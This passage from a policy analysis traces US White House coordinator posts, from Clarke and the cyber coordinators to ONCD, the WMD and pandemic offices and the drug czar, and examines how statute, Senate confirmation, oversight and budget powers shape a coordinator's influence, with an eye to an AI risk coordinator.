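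### Homeland Security takes over

According to The Washington Times (2009), three documents made the Department of Homeland Security the government's focal point for cybersecurity: the law creating the department, the new strategy, and a presidential directive later in 2003.

The move gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, which had its own budget and employees, as Clarke never had. It also put the responsible official much further from the president. Amit Yoran, the first director of the department's cyber division, reported to the secretary through an assistant secretary and an under secretary, and he resigned in October 2004 after about a year. Even the secretary had no power over the Pentagon or the Treasury, which could treat Homeland Security's requests as coming from an equal.

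Obama ordered a 60-day review of federal cybersecurity on 9 February 2009, and the White House's *President Obama Directs the National Security and Homeland Security Advisors* (2009) named Melissa Hathaway to lead it. Her report, the White House's *Cyberspace Policy Review*, concluded that no single person or body was responsible for coordinating federal cybersecurity. Many agencies had overlapping powers, and none had enough authority to settle conflicts between them. The report credited programmes from the previous two years with "great strides" in getting agencies to work together. A task force under the director of national intelligence, not Homeland Security, was monitoring those programmes. The reviewers recommended a White House official, which gave them some reason to describe the situation without one as chaotic, but they had worked with the agencies and consulted widely outside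 government.

### Howard Schmidt and the second double line

At Purdue University in July 2008, Obama, then a candidate, promised a national cyber adviser "who will report directly to me". Baldor (2009), in *PROMISES, PROMISES*, pointed out that the post he announced on 29 May 2009 fell short of this. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue, also noted the lower rank. The Cyberspace Policy Review recommended an official who would report to the NSC and also belong to the National Economic Council. Linking the post to both councils made sense because private companies own most of the networks, so nearly every security measure has an economic cost. The review said the official should neither run operations nor make policy alone. It also said he would need "clear presidential support", and Obama promised him "regular access to me", as PBS (2009) reported.

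The job was then vacant for seven months, until Obama appointed Howard Schmidt, who had been vice chair of Clarke's board, on 22 December 2009. Schmidt was a special assistant to the president, two grades below the assistants to the president who run the White House's main offices.

GAO's *Cyberspace Policy* (2010) found that agencies had fully carried out two of the review's 24 recommendations, by appointing a coordinator and a privacy official. The other 22 were partly done, and 16 of those had no milestones or plans for completion. The partial work included a new education programme and a draft strategy for online identity. Agency officials said they were moving slowly because nobody had assigned them roles and because the coordinator's post had been vacant for seven months.

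GAO accepted that explanation in part, and it is plausible, but a vacancy is also a convenient excuse for an agency. When GAO briefed congressional staff in August 2010, Schmidt had been in office for about seven months and still hadn't assigned the roles, which was his task under the review. He may have needed more time, or he may have lacked the standing to tell departments what their roles were. Nothing in GAO's account suggests that the double reporting line was the cause. The clearer lesson is that a promise of regular access to the president has no effect until someone holds the post.

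### Daniel, Joyce and abolition

Michael Daniel succeeded Schmidt in June 2012 after a long career at OMB and stayed until the end of Obama's presidency. The clearest achievement of his time was Presidential Policy Directive 41 of July 2016, which settled in advance which agency would lead each part of the response to a major cyberattack. The FBI would lead the investigation, and Homeland Security would help the victims. The directive made roughly the assignment of roles that GAO had found missing six years earlier, but only for emergencies.

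Daniel could not make agencies secure their networks. In 2015 the federal Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of more than 21 million people. Its inspector general had warned about its security for years.

Daniel's reporting line also limited what the president saw. In the summer of 2016, his staff were drafting options for retaliating against Russia for interfering in the US election when Susan Rice, then national security adviser, told him to stop. Daniel confirmed this to the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2018 and added that work on protecting the election continued. Rice may have had good reasons, such as fear of leaks or escalation. But a coordinator who reports through an adviser can present an option to the president only if the adviser allows it.

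Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official who became Donald Trump's cybersecurity coordinator in March 2017, depended even more on one superior, the homeland security adviser Tom Bossert. Joyce knew the technical subject as well as anyone who had held the post. In November 2017 he published rules that earlier administrations had mostly kept secret, which set out how the government decides whether to disclose software flaws it has found or keep them for spying. John Bolton took over as national security adviser on 9 April 2018, and Bossert was out the next day. Joyce soon announced that he was returning to NSA, and in May Bolton abolished the post. The NSC justified this by saying that two senior directors on its staff already handled cyber policy.

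Joyce was removed from the structure when an incoming adviser reorganised his staff. This required no vote and, as far as the public record shows, no decision about whether cybersecurity still needed a coordinator. Congress created ONCD in January 2021 partly in response.

### Tom Ridge across the hall

Ridge was close to the president, unlike the cyber coordinators. Bush created Ridge's Office of Homeland Security on 8 October 2001 by executive order, *Establishing the Office of Homeland Security and the Homeland Security Council* (White House, 2001). Ridge was an assistant to the president, the top White House rank, and worked across the hall from the Oval Office. He was responsible for the agenda and papers of a new cabinet-level council, and for recording the president's decisions there. In an attack, he would be the president's main contact for the domestic response. Agencies had to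 give him information on terrorist threats inside the country, as far as the law allowed.

He had little formal power over the agencies. The order left their legal authority unchanged, and he could borrow their employees only with the approval of the White House chief of staff. He could tell OMB how much money he thought homeland security needed, but OMB did not have to agree.

Ridge produced a national strategy in July 2002 and a colour-coded system of public terrorism alerts. He had less success when agencies had something to lose. Around the end of 2001 he proposed merging the main border agencies, but the plan stalled after the departments that owned them objected. In June 2002 Bush asked Congress for a Department of Homeland Security that would absorb the Customs Service, the immigration service and the Coast Guard, and Congress agreed that November.

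Ridge failed to get agencies to comply when they disagreed, but he later got more than he had first asked for because the president went to Congress. It is unclear how much Ridge contributed to this, since senators had been pressing for a homeland security department for months and Bush had at first resisted. The case shows that even excellent access may not be enough for a coordinator who wants to take people and money away from a cabinet secretary. The president has to want the change enough to use political capital on it, and in this case he also needed a law.

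### Can anyone design access?

There is a serious argument that design can't determine whether a president listens to the coordinator, because presidents listen to people they trust and an organisation chart can't create that trust. John Costello and Mark Montgomery, who had worked on the proposal for a National Cyber Director, wrote that the director's effectiveness depends on "proximity to—and the confidence of—the president", as Frazier recounts.

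Frazier's own example from 2026 supports them. Trump withdrew an order on AI and cybersecurity hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly at the urging of David Sacks, who had already left his job as the White House's AI adviser. Neither the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, nor the treasury secretary, who had pushed for the order, got advance notice. Trump signed an order on the subject on 2 June, so Sacks may have won only a delay or some changes. But when Trump withdrew the first order, Sacks had better access to him than Cairncross, the responsible official, even though Sacks held no office.

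Clarke was powerful despite the heavy restrictions in the 1998 directive because Berger and Clinton wanted him to be. He lost most of that power when Rice and Hadley enforced the formal reporting line, since his power had never been written down.

Langevin, Gallagher and Spaulding (2020) argue the opposite in *U.S. Cybersecurity Preparedness and H.R. 7331, the National Cyber Director Act*. All three were members of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to write a cyber strategy. They told a House committee that the coordinator's influence had "fluctuated across administrations" because the role had always rested on White House policy alone. They wanted the national cyber director to be an assistant to the president and a member of the NSC by law. They also wanted the director to be able to convene NSC meetings, and White House offices to consult the director early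 when making cyber policy.

These proposals closely match the steps by which access becomes influence. Early consultation lets the coordinator see drafts, and as an NSC member he can attend its meetings. High rank leaves fewer people between him and the president when he wants to appeal. A president can also give him an office in the West Wing, as Bush did for Ridge, and visiting cabinet secretaries will notice that he works there. The president does not have to like the coordinator for any of these arrangements to be made.

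A rule cannot make the president agree or stop him from deciding elsewhere. Clinton made his most sensitive decisions on bin Laden in the Small Group, outside the regular committees. Clarke was a member, but a coordinator whom Clinton distrusted could have had a guaranteed seat on the Principals Committee and still missed those decisions. The 9/11 Commission agreed that the quality of the people matters more than "the quality of the wiring diagrams", but added that although good people can overcome bad structures, they "should not have to".

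Formal access rights seem to matter in the ordinary case, in which the president neither relies on the coordinator nor distrusts him but is busy. A president who is paying close attention will find the people he wants to hear from, whatever the organization chart says, but otherwise he will hear what the regular process brings him, and formal rights determine whether that includes the coordinator's view. Formal access is therefore most valuable to a coordinator whose issue hasn't yet become urgent, as was the case for Clarke with al-Qaeda in early 2001.

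The events of 2001 also expose a weakness in the Solarium members' proposal. Their director could convene the NSC only if the national security adviser or another senior White House official agreed. Clarke had a seat but could not get a meeting because the adviser was reluctant. A stronger rule would entitle the coordinator to a meeting of the principals within, say, thirty days of a written request. The national security adviser would object, with some justification, that every official thinks his own issue deserves the cabinet's time, so the rule would need to limit the coordinator to perhaps two or three requests a year. Under such a rule, Bush's principals would have had to discuss Clarke's list in February, though they could still have rejected everything on it.

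## Statutory basis and Senate confirmation

A coordinator has the right to call meetings only while the document granting it remains in force. Bolton could abolish the cybersecurity coordinator's post in 2018 because it rested on White House practice alone. Sean Cairncross had no legal protection against losing his job as National Cyber Director in November 2026, but his office stayed open with its legal duties intact because only Congress can close it.

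### What a law can and cannot provide

A law can give a coordinator a separate budget, while a White House aide depends on what the chief of staff allots. Congress still has to appropriate the money, though. The Senate confirmed Chris Inglis as the first director of the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) in June 2021, according to GAO. But Congress didn't appropriate the office's first $21 million until November, so he had hardly any staff for his first months.

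Legal duties also give outsiders something to check. If a law requires a yearly report on whether agencies are carrying out a strategy, a senator can ask why the report is late if it is late, and GAO can audit its contents. Senate confirmation adds a hearing where senators can extract promises from the nominee, often including one to return and testify.

No law can make a president trust the person in the post. The National Cyber Director serves "at the pleasure of the President", who can dismiss the director without giving a reason. Congress could have tried to restrict dismissal, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down such a restriction for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An adviser in the president's own office would have an even weaker claim to such protection.

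A president can also leave a statutory post empty. At an October 2009 hearing, recorded in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Presidential Advice and Senate Consent* (2011), Senator Roland Burris asked whether any law obliges the president to appoint even a secretary of state. Lee Casey, a former Justice Department lawyer, knew of none, but said a president who wants the secretary's legal functions performed probably has to appoint one. This helps explain why presidents fill some posts and ignore others. They need certain officials to lawfully use the powers Congress has given a department, but they can get advice from anyone.

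### The National Cyber Director's duties

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission proposed the position of National Cyber Director in 2020 so that the job would no longer depend on White House policy alone. According to Frazier, Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman on the commission, argued that only a White House official with authority over policy and budgets could produce one strategy for the whole government.

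According to an explainer in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, the director would carry out a strategy set by the NSC, stay out of offensive and intelligence operations, and complement existing organisations instead of duplicating them. These limits were part of the design from the start and probably reduced the number of agencies with a reason to fight the bill.

Congress created the post of National Cyber Director in section 1752 of the defence authorisation act for 2021. The text, now in the U.S. Code as *National Cyber Director*, lists eight duties, all subject to the president's "authority, direction, and control".

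| Duty | What the director does | What limits him |
|---|---|---|
| A | Acts as the president's principal adviser on coordinating cybersecurity policy, including policy on emerging technology | The president can ask someone else |
| B | Advises the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the agencies on national cyber policy | They get the advice "for their consideration" |
| C | Leads the coordination of the national cyber strategy: monitors agencies, recommends changes in their organisation and staffing, comments on their budgets and reports every year | Agency heads can reject his recommendations |
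| D | Leads the coordination of joint plans for responding to major cyberattacks, and sees that agencies practise and update them | Agencies keep control of their own operations |
| E | Prepares the federal response to major attacks and ensures that it follows the plans | The president has to approve the plans, and the director cannot order anyone to follow them |
| F | Consults company leaders on cybersecurity and emerging technology | He does so in support of CISA, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads |
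| G | Reports to Congress every year on cyber threats, including threats from new technology | Nobody has to act on the report |
| H | Takes on whatever else the president assigns | He depends on the president for any addition |

Duties D and E come closest to real authority because they make the director responsible for "ensuring" that things happen, but the law gives him no means of doing so. A later subsection leaves every agency head's authority unchanged and bars the director from directing criminal investigations, military operations, diplomacy or intelligence work. He can hire staff, sign contracts and issue rules for carrying out his own functions, but those rules cannot give him new powers.

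In the grid case, the director would have a clear claim to be involved, since an AI model that can break into utilities is an emerging technology that weakens the country's cybersecurity. His best opportunity would have come months earlier, when he could have drawn up a plan under duty D that settled who decides whether to warn the utilities. The law requires such plans to contain "clear lines of authority". By the tenth day, with NSA objecting and no plan in place, he cannot direct NSA's intelligence work or change the classification of its evidence. He can advise the agencies to compromise and tell the president if they refuse.

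John Costello and Mark Montgomery saw this weakness at once, writing in a passage Frazier quotes that the law gives the National Cyber Director responsibilities "but few authorities independent of those already vested in the president". DeBacker (2021), in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight of the National Cyber Director*, went through the duties one by one and concluded that the director has no independent authority except to hire staff, and that in the executive branch's view of the law he is just another presidential adviser.

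DeBacker, a lawyer who has headed the Justice Department's foreign investment section, also pointed out that a president may delegate his own legal powers to an official whom the Senate has confirmed, but not to an ordinary White House aide. The president could, for example, let the director approve the response plans. He could also delegate powers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government move its orders to the front of a company's queue and demand certain information from industry. A director with those powers would have some line authority, and companies and agencies would have to deal with him even if they thought little of his advice. The president could take the powers back at any time, so delegation makes the post more useful to a president who already wants to use it.

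In a 2025 article for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, Montgomery and Annie Fixler wrote that the Office of the National Cyber Director "has not performed up to expectations", especially in making federal cyber policy coherent. Their criticism carries more weight because they described themselves as two of the office's leading advocates. They blamed the difficulty of the job and turf wars inside the Executive Office of the President, so it remains unclear whether a stronger statute would have helped.

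### The trade representative

Frazier's model for a stronger statute is the US trade representative, who also works in the EOP. Until the 1950s the State Department led trade negotiations, and members of Congress thought it was deciding trade questions on foreign policy grounds. In 1962 Congress created a special representative to take over the talks. Jimmy Carter's administration gave the office more duties and resources, and by the end of the 1970s Congress had passed a law giving the representative "primary responsibility" for developing trade policy and coordinating its implementation. The representative is also the president's principal adviser on trade and the country's chief negotiator.

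Frazier proposes giving the National Cyber Director "primary responsibility" within the EOP for cyber strategy and "lead responsibility" for the response to emerging cyber risks. He would also let ONCD stop agencies from issuing conflicting cyber rules. The wording would help in some disputes. For example, if the NSC staff and the director each began writing a strategy, the director could point to the law.

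The trade representative's influence probably comes more from the office's duties and powers than from the phrase. Foreign governments deal with the representative because they have to negotiate with that office, and under the Trade Act of 1974 the representative can investigate unfair foreign practices and impose tariffs, subject to the president's direction. Congress took the job of negotiating away from the State Department and gave it to the new official. Doing the same for cybersecurity would mean taking a job away from CISA, NSA or OMB, which would be much harder to pass than a change of wording.

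Even the trade representative's position depends on the president. The statute did not prevent Donald Trump from having his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, lead the trade talks with China in 2025, with the trade representative alongside him.

### A post that presidents left empty

The clearest failure of a statutory coordinator is the post Congress created in the EOP in August 2007 to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their use by terrorists. On paper, the post was in some ways stronger than the cyber director's. The U.S. Code's *Office of the United States Coordinator* makes the coordinator the president's principal adviser on the whole subject, requires Senate confirmation for the coordinator and a deputy, and bars both from holding another federal job. The deputy takes over whenever the coordinator's post is vacant.

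George W. Bush signed the law but did not nominate anyone for the post. His administration called it "unnecessary" because the executive branch already had extensive ways to coordinate its work, according to *Time to Name a Coordinator for WMD Proliferation* (Reif, 2008). The provision for a deputy to take over had no effect because there was no deputy either.

A commission Congress had set up to study these weapons found little to support Bush's explanation. It counted nearly 200 committees and working groups on the subject and related matters in the chapter *Government Organization and Culture* of its 2008 report. The deputy national security adviser for counterterrorism told the commission he spent only about 15% of his time exclusively on terrorism with such weapons. One agency official said that "there are some issues that nobody manages" and that others had too many managers.

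Yet the commission advised Congress to abolish the Senate-confirmed office and keep only the requirement for a senior adviser. Confirmed officials normally testify before Congress, but NSC staff advise the president in confidence and do not testify. The commission therefore expected a president to keep a confirmed coordinator off the NSC staff, which would separate the coordinator from the people who ran the meetings. It wanted an adviser who had the authority to call meetings and settle disputes, and whom the agencies would regard as the president's alter ego.

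Barack Obama made Gary Samore his White House coordinator for arms control and weapons of mass destruction, without Senate confirmation. The Counter Extremism Project's *Gary Samore* describes him as the president's principal adviser on all such matters, in nearly the same words as the 2007 law. Obama evidently wanted a coordinator, but not in the position Congress had designed. Samore held the job for four years and represented the United States in preparations for the nuclear security summits of 2010 and 2012.

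Senator Susan Collins, who had helped write the 2007 law, was furious that two presidents had ignored it. At the 2009 hearing, she doubted that Bush's administration had ever objected to the bill. But according to the commission's report, the administration had called the post unnecessary and raised constitutional concerns about a Senate-confirmed official inside the NSC. Collins's argument that Bush could have vetoed the bill was stronger. Casey thought the post remained empty because presidents felt it came too close to their authority, and he questioned whether Congress may choose a president's chief adviser for him.

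Collins replied that Congress does this all the time, citing the director of national intelligence and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Presidents do fill those posts, but the director of national intelligence has legal authority over the intelligence agencies' work, and the head of FEMA runs a disaster-relief agency. The coordinator on weapons of mass destruction would mainly have advised, planned and overseen, which Bush's and Obama's own staff could do. In 2026, nineteen years after Congress passed it, the law was still in the U.S. Code, and apparently no president had ever filled the post.

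### An office without Senate confirmation

Congress took a different approach to pandemics in December 2022, when it created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the Executive Office of the President, with a director whom the president appoints without Senate confirmation. This avoided the confirmation process that had worried the commission on weapons of mass destruction. Joe Biden opened the office in July 2023 with Paul Friedrichs as director. Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general, had been working on biological threats at the National Security Council.

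The office barely functioned after Biden left. Trump brought in Gerald Parker, an experienced biosecurity official, to lead White House work on pandemics, but Parker worked mainly from the NSC staff and resigned in July 2025. Press reports that year described the statutory office as having little or no staff. The law and the office's duties were the same under both presidents, so the difference came from what each president wanted. Dropping Senate confirmation makes a post easier to fill but doesn't make a president want to fill it.

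Presidents of both parties have kept the drug czar's office running, which shows that a statutory coordinator can fare much better than the pandemic office did. One difference is that the drug czar's office distributes grants, so governors, police chiefs and members of Congress notice if it stops working. Nobody outside the government depended on the pandemic office in that way.

### Congress cuts off the pay

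Congress can also use the law against coordinators it dislikes. In December 2011 and January 2014, it banned pay for four posts in the Obama administration, according to the Congressional Research Service: the coordinators for health reform, climate and urban affairs, and the treasury secretary's adviser on the car industry, who was also the senior counselor for manufacturing policy. To stop Obama from just changing the titles, Congress also denied money for any "substantially similar positions".

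The bans probably had little effect on who advised Obama. He had dropped the health and climate posts by 2011, before the December act passed. Nancy-Ann DeParle, who had run the health office, had already become a deputy White House chief of staff, a job the ban didn't cover.

Congress can therefore abolish a title much more easily than it can remove an adviser, so a president should still be able to rely on a particular aide for AI policy. But a funding ban threatens an office with a dozen experts more than it threatens one trusted adviser, because the office's staff need salaries.

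### The removal of Sean Cairncross

The Senate confirmed Cairncross by 59 votes to 35 on 2 August 2025, as Inside Cybersecurity reported. He had been an executive at the Republican National Committee and had never worked in cybersecurity, but Inglis, the first director, endorsed him. When Senator Gary Peters asked about his lack of cybersecurity experience at his confirmation hearing, Cairncross acknowledged that he had no technical background and pointed to his experience at organisations that hackers had targeted.

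Cairncross lasted less than sixteen months as national cyber director, and accounts of his removal differ. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, wrote that Cairncross was "leaving" and that a White House official had confirmed his departure. Stephen Miller, one of Trump's most senior aides, had reportedly pushed for his removal on the grounds that he lacked the credentials for the job. *White House replaces national cyber director amid widespread tech outages* (ABC News, 2026) cited a source close to the White House who said Cairncross had been fired. In that account, Trump fully supported the change and also believed that Cairncross lacked strong credentials. Both accounts could be true if Miller proposed the removal and Trump agreed, but they leave it unclear who made the decision.

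Both versions give the same reason, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Cairncross's credentials were no worse in November 2026 than when Trump nominated him. The pressure on the office had changed. A week of technology outages had alarmed the public, although officials insisted that no cyberattack had caused them. Months earlier, Bessent had reportedly worried that Cairncross was moving too slowly on the risks that AI models posed to banks and infrastructure. The outages or Bessent's concerns could have made a known weakness intolerable, or the White House may have wanted to show that it was responding to the outages.

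In this episode, senators heard about the weakness from the nominee himself and still approved him by a wide margin, although supporters of Senate confirmation expect it to screen out unqualified people. Their approval also did not make him harder to remove.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over as acting director. A permanent successor will need confirmation by the Senate, which Democrats will control from January 2027. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets a president temporarily move a Senate-confirmed official such as Davies into a vacant post, normally for up to 210 days and for longer while a nomination is pending. The act applies when the previous official dies, resigns or becomes unable to do the job. Lawyers disagree about whether being fired counts, so it could matter legally whether Cairncross resigned or Trump fired him. However, few people would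 have grounds to sue, because the director has little power to give orders.

The statute did make a difference. When Rob Joyce left in 2018, no post remained for a successor, whereas Davies inherited an office with a staff, a budget and eight legal duties. But confirmation slows replacements. ONCD had no confirmed director for roughly 22 of the about 70 months between its creation and Cairncross's removal. Presidents caused part of that delay by nominating people late, and Obama took seven months to fill a cybersecurity post that needed no confirmation.

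### Who answers to Congress

The argument over accountability peaked in 2009. Robert Byrd, a Democrat and the Senate's strictest defender of its own powers, warned Obama in a letter that February that White House staff could accumulate power quickly and upset the constitutional balance. Collins counted at least 18 new czars, none of whom the Senate had vetted. When Senator Russ Feingold called a hearing that October, the administration sent no witnesses, only a three-page letter from White House counsel Gregory Craig, according to the Wilson Center's *Policy Czars Fuel White House Power Surge*.

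Craig replied that the White House czars hold no legal power. "Their one and only role is to advise the President," he wrote, so they are not officers and need no confirmation. Lawyers outside the White House largely agreed, including Halstead, an attorney at the Congressional Research Service. In his written testimony, *Presidential Advice and Senate Consent*, Casey (2009) distinguished an administration's policy from the government's. A president may set his administration's policy however he likes, with any advisers he chooses. To make it binding, he needs a statute, a treaty, a regulation that a lawful officer signs, or an order that he signs himself.

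Craig went too far when he extended this defence to czars in the agencies. Point of Order's *Obama's Czars and the Appointments Clause* (2009), a legal blog post, gave the example of Todd Stern, the State Department's climate envoy and the administration's chief climate negotiator. The Justice Department opinion that Craig relied on treats conducting foreign negotiations as the work of a federal officer.

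Collins's best example was Carol Browner, Obama's White House coordinator for energy and climate. Browner had negotiated new emission standards with the car companies, although the Supreme Court had held in 2007 that this responsibility belonged to the Environmental Protection Agency. Casey told Collins to question the agency's head, who had to approve the standards before they became binding. "You sign it, you buy it," he said. Collins answered that the officials who signed hadn't conducted the negotiations and could not explain them.

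Senator Robert Bennett had seen the same problem from inside Nixon's administration. He was urging Caspar Weinberger, the head of OMB, to accept a proposal when Weinberger left the room and ran into John Ehrlichman, a White House aide. Weinberger came back grinning and said Ehrlichman had said no, which ended the meeting. Casey replied that the cabinet officers could have insisted on hearing it from the president. That is true, but an official who does so often will soon become unwelcome.

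Craig was right about the law, but Collins accurately described how decisions get made. She proposed a narrow remedy that would deny funds to non-statutory White House staff who coordinate policy between agencies unless the president certified that they would answer reasonable requests to testify. She also wanted a report on their activities twice a year. The amendment fell on a procedural objection, so the Senate never voted on its merits. Tom Ridge, who had followed Bush's instructions in refusing to testify when he was homeland security adviser, supported the idea for aides who carry out policy but was undecided about those who only coordinate it.

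Putting a coordinator's job into law does not ensure full oversight of the office. DeBacker expected the executive branch to protect the National Cyber Director from Congress much as it protects the NSC staff. Committees would have to try the agencies first, and would usually get briefings or written answers instead of internal documents. The Freedom of Information Act would not reach the director's files, because an office that only advises the president does not count as an agency. A nominee's promise to testify creates political pressure to appear but is not legally binding.

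In practice, coordinators have been more open than that. The drug czar testifies, as did Inglis and his successor, Harry Coker. Coordinators also don't have to work in secret. Harold Relyea, a former specialist at the Congressional Research Service, told the 2009 hearing that Franklin Roosevelt's production czars had appeared before Harry Truman's wartime investigating committee, William Knudsen once and Donald Nelson three times. Officials from their two agencies appeared another 41 times in two years.

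Testifying before Congress can give a coordinator influence without the president's help. If Commerce misses a deadline for testing AI models, the coordinator's threat to say so in public may persuade the department to hurry. The threat is limited because OMB normally clears officials' testimony in advance and the president can fire a coordinator who embarrasses him. A coordinator who testifies may also lose the access he needs to do the job if colleagues stop telling him things.

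Congress has tried to settle its access to a coordinator's office in advance only for the coordinator on weapons of mass destruction, a post that presidents left empty. The 2007 law on that post provides that placing the coordinator in the EOP does not affect Congress's access to the office's documents or staff. Section 1752 contains no such clause for the cyber director. A law for an AI coordinator could take a middle course by requiring public testimony on which agencies have met their deadlines and which have refused requests, while keeping advice to the president confidential. A president would have less reason to leave such a post empty than one whose files were open to every committee.

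## Budget authority

A coordinator may use a hearing to shame the Commerce Department into promising more tests of AI models, but the department still needs money to pay the testers. Barry McCaffrey, Bill Clinton's drug czar, quoted Colin Powell's advice on this in remarks published by the White House (1997): "don't tell me about your policies, tell me about your budget." A coordinator's authority over agency budgets can range from a right to comment on them to a right to decide what agencies request.

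### The budget year

The federal fiscal year begins in October, and agencies start planning for it about eighteen months earlier. For fiscal year 2029, a coordinator could enter the process at these points:

| When | What happens | What a coordinator might do |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2027 | OMB tells agencies what their requests should contain | Issue guidance, alone or with OMB |
| Summer 2027 | Bureaus send draft requests to their departments, which combine and cut them | Review the drafts and ask for changes |
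| September and October 2027 | Departments send their requests to OMB | Certify each request as adequate, or refuse |
| November and December 2027 | OMB sends back its decisions, known as "passback", and agencies appeal | Appeal for more money on an agency's behalf |
| February 2028 | The president sends the budget to Congress | Defend it in testimony |
| From October 2028 | Agencies spend what Congress has voted | Block, redirect or transfer money |

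A coordinator can most easily influence an agency's budget request before the agency has written it, but coordinators often act too late. By law, the drug czar's Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) must send agencies its recommendations by 1 July. GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2011) reports that officials at three of the six agencies questioned said the recommendations had arrived after they finished their own drafts. In 2009 ONDCP waited for a new director, whom the Senate confirmed in May. In 2010 it published its drug strategy three months late, which delayed everything that depended on the strategy. It sent its recommendations in June both years, which met the legal deadline but was too late for those agencies. Officials at three agencies said they would prefer to receive the recommendations in February or March.

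The budget calendar is also too slow for advanced AI. Suppose a coordinator discovers in January 2028 that CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, cannot test a new kind of model. The president's budget for fiscal 2029 is nearly finished by then, so new money would normally arrive in October 2029 at the earliest, 21 months later. Congress can vote extra money sooner but does so mainly in emergencies. An AI coordinator therefore has more need than a drug czar for some power over money Congress has already voted.

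### What OMB already controls

Any coordinator who wants a say over budgets has to compete with OMB or work through it. Pasachoff's *The President's Budget as a Source of Agency Policy Control* describes seven "levers" that OMB uses to steer agencies. While preparing the president's budget, OMB tells agencies what to request, approves or changes what they submit, and forbids them to reveal where they disagreed with the result. After Congress has approved the money, OMB specifies how agencies may spend it and monitors their work. OMB also turns the president's management agenda into instructions for each agency and ties those instructions to the agency's budget.

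OMB has about 500 staff, most of them civil servants, according to *The Office of Management and Budget*, a guide by former OMB officials Anderson, Breul and colleagues. Program examiners, who work near the bottom of the hierarchy, are the first to review an agency's request. They question the agency and recommend what to fund. The OMB director settles most of the remaining disputes, and very few reach the president. Examiners are trained to be sceptical, and Pasachoff cites an account in which the rest of the government expects them to say "No".

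Quick access to the president helps an AI coordinator in a crisis, but in October, access to the OMB examiner who handles Commerce's budget may matter more. Some OMB directors invite White House policy staff to the meetings where examiners present their recommendations, and others keep them out. Clinton's OMB occasionally invited senior NSC officials to the meetings on national security budgets.

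A coordinator can save OMB's budget examiners work by totaling what the government spends on AI risk and pointing out where two agencies plan to pay for the same test. OMB's five budget offices each cover a group of agencies, so one examiner weighs AI testing against Commerce's other work while another weighs AI security against the Pentagon's. Examiners can share information, and Pasachoff counts coordination among OMB's strengths, but probably none of them is responsible for calculating that total.

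### The National Cyber Director's review

The weakest budget power is the right to comment on agencies' budget requests, because agency heads can ignore the comments. It is the only budget power the National Cyber Director has.

The National Cyber Director's comments carry more weight when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) signs them too. In 2022, 2023 and 2024, OMB and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) issued joint memos that listed cybersecurity priorities for agencies' budget requests. Under the 2023 memo, the two offices would also review the requests together and tell agencies about gaps. An agency that ignores ONCD alone risks little, but one that ignores a joint memo may have to explain itself to the OMB examiner who recommends its funding.

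White House aides with no legal budget role have also worked with OMB to tell agencies what funding to request. In a July 2014 memo, Barack Obama's homeland security adviser and the acting head of OMB told State, Defense and several other departments what to request for countering biological threats. According to Pasachoff, the memo included about five single-spaced pages of findings and instructions. An AI coordinator could do the same now, without a new law, if the OMB director agreed.

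But OMB sets the terms of such partnerships. In June 2010, during a freeze on domestic spending, the drug czar's office signed a budget memo with OMB and the Domestic Policy Council. The memo required agencies to propose a cut elsewhere for every increase in their drug programmes. This made the requests more realistic, but it also meant that the drug czar's office had endorsed a limit on drug spending.

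To judge whether agencies are requesting enough, a coordinator has to know what the strategy costs. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) found that ONCD's plan for carrying out the 2023 cyber strategy listed 69 initiatives without cost estimates. ONCD's staff replied that estimating the cost of the whole strategy was unrealistic. But GAO had recommended estimates only for the initiatives that warranted them, such as those likely to be expensive, and it has kept that recommendation despite ONCD's disagreement.

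In July 2024, according to GAO's updates on the audit, ONCD gave a different reason. It said it could not publish cost estimates for the initiatives because OMB restricts what agencies may disclose about future budgets. This reason is better than the first, but it only explains why the public can't see the estimates. ONCD could still prepare them and use them in private with OMB, and perhaps it has. ONCD also pointed to its joint memos with OMB, which GAO called a good step but no substitute for estimates. By August 2025 ONCD had told GAO nothing further.

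Congress could require the AI risk coordinator to publish funding estimates, as it does for the drug czar. The drug czar's strategy must estimate the federal funding needed for each goal and project budget priorities for five years (Sacco and Finklea, 2021, *Office of National Drug Control Policy and Its Role*). A similar clause in a law on AI risk would give the coordinator published estimates to hold agencies to.

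In January 2025, as he was leaving the post of National Cyber Director, Harry Coker said that guidance was good but "We need to give budget direction when it comes to cybersecurity", as reported in Defense One's *US has 'a lot of work to do' on network defenses*. Because he was leaving, he had less to gain from this power than most officials would. He also said the office did not need a bigger role in offensive cyber operations.

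Nine months later the successor project to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission reached a similar view. In the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, Ma and Montgomery (2025) wrote that ONCD can review budgets but "has no authority to align cyber investments across departments", which leaves resources "missing, fragmented, or duplicative". They are right about the law, but their remedy is less convincing. They want Donald Trump to issue an executive order giving ONCD "review authority over agency cyber budgets", but the director already has a right of review. The order would add something if it also set rules for how OMB handles the director's comments, for example by requiring a written answer to each objection before passback. Trump could order that without Congress, since OMB works for him.

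### The drug czar and the Pentagon

The drug czar has a stronger power, called certification. Under the 1988 law that created the post, agencies send the drug czar their drug budgets before OMB sees them, and he declares in writing whether each is adequate for the national drug strategy. If he finds a request inadequate, he has to specify what would make it adequate. The law said department heads "shall comply" with those changes before they send their budgets to OMB.

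GAO's *Drug Control* (1999) describes one round of this process, for the 1999 budget. The Pentagon proposed $809 million for drug control, less than the $848 million Congress had approved for the year before. In September 1997 McCaffrey asked for another $141 million: $75 million to reduce coca growing in the Andes, $30 million for the National Guard, $24 million for work with Mexico and $12 million for the Caribbean.

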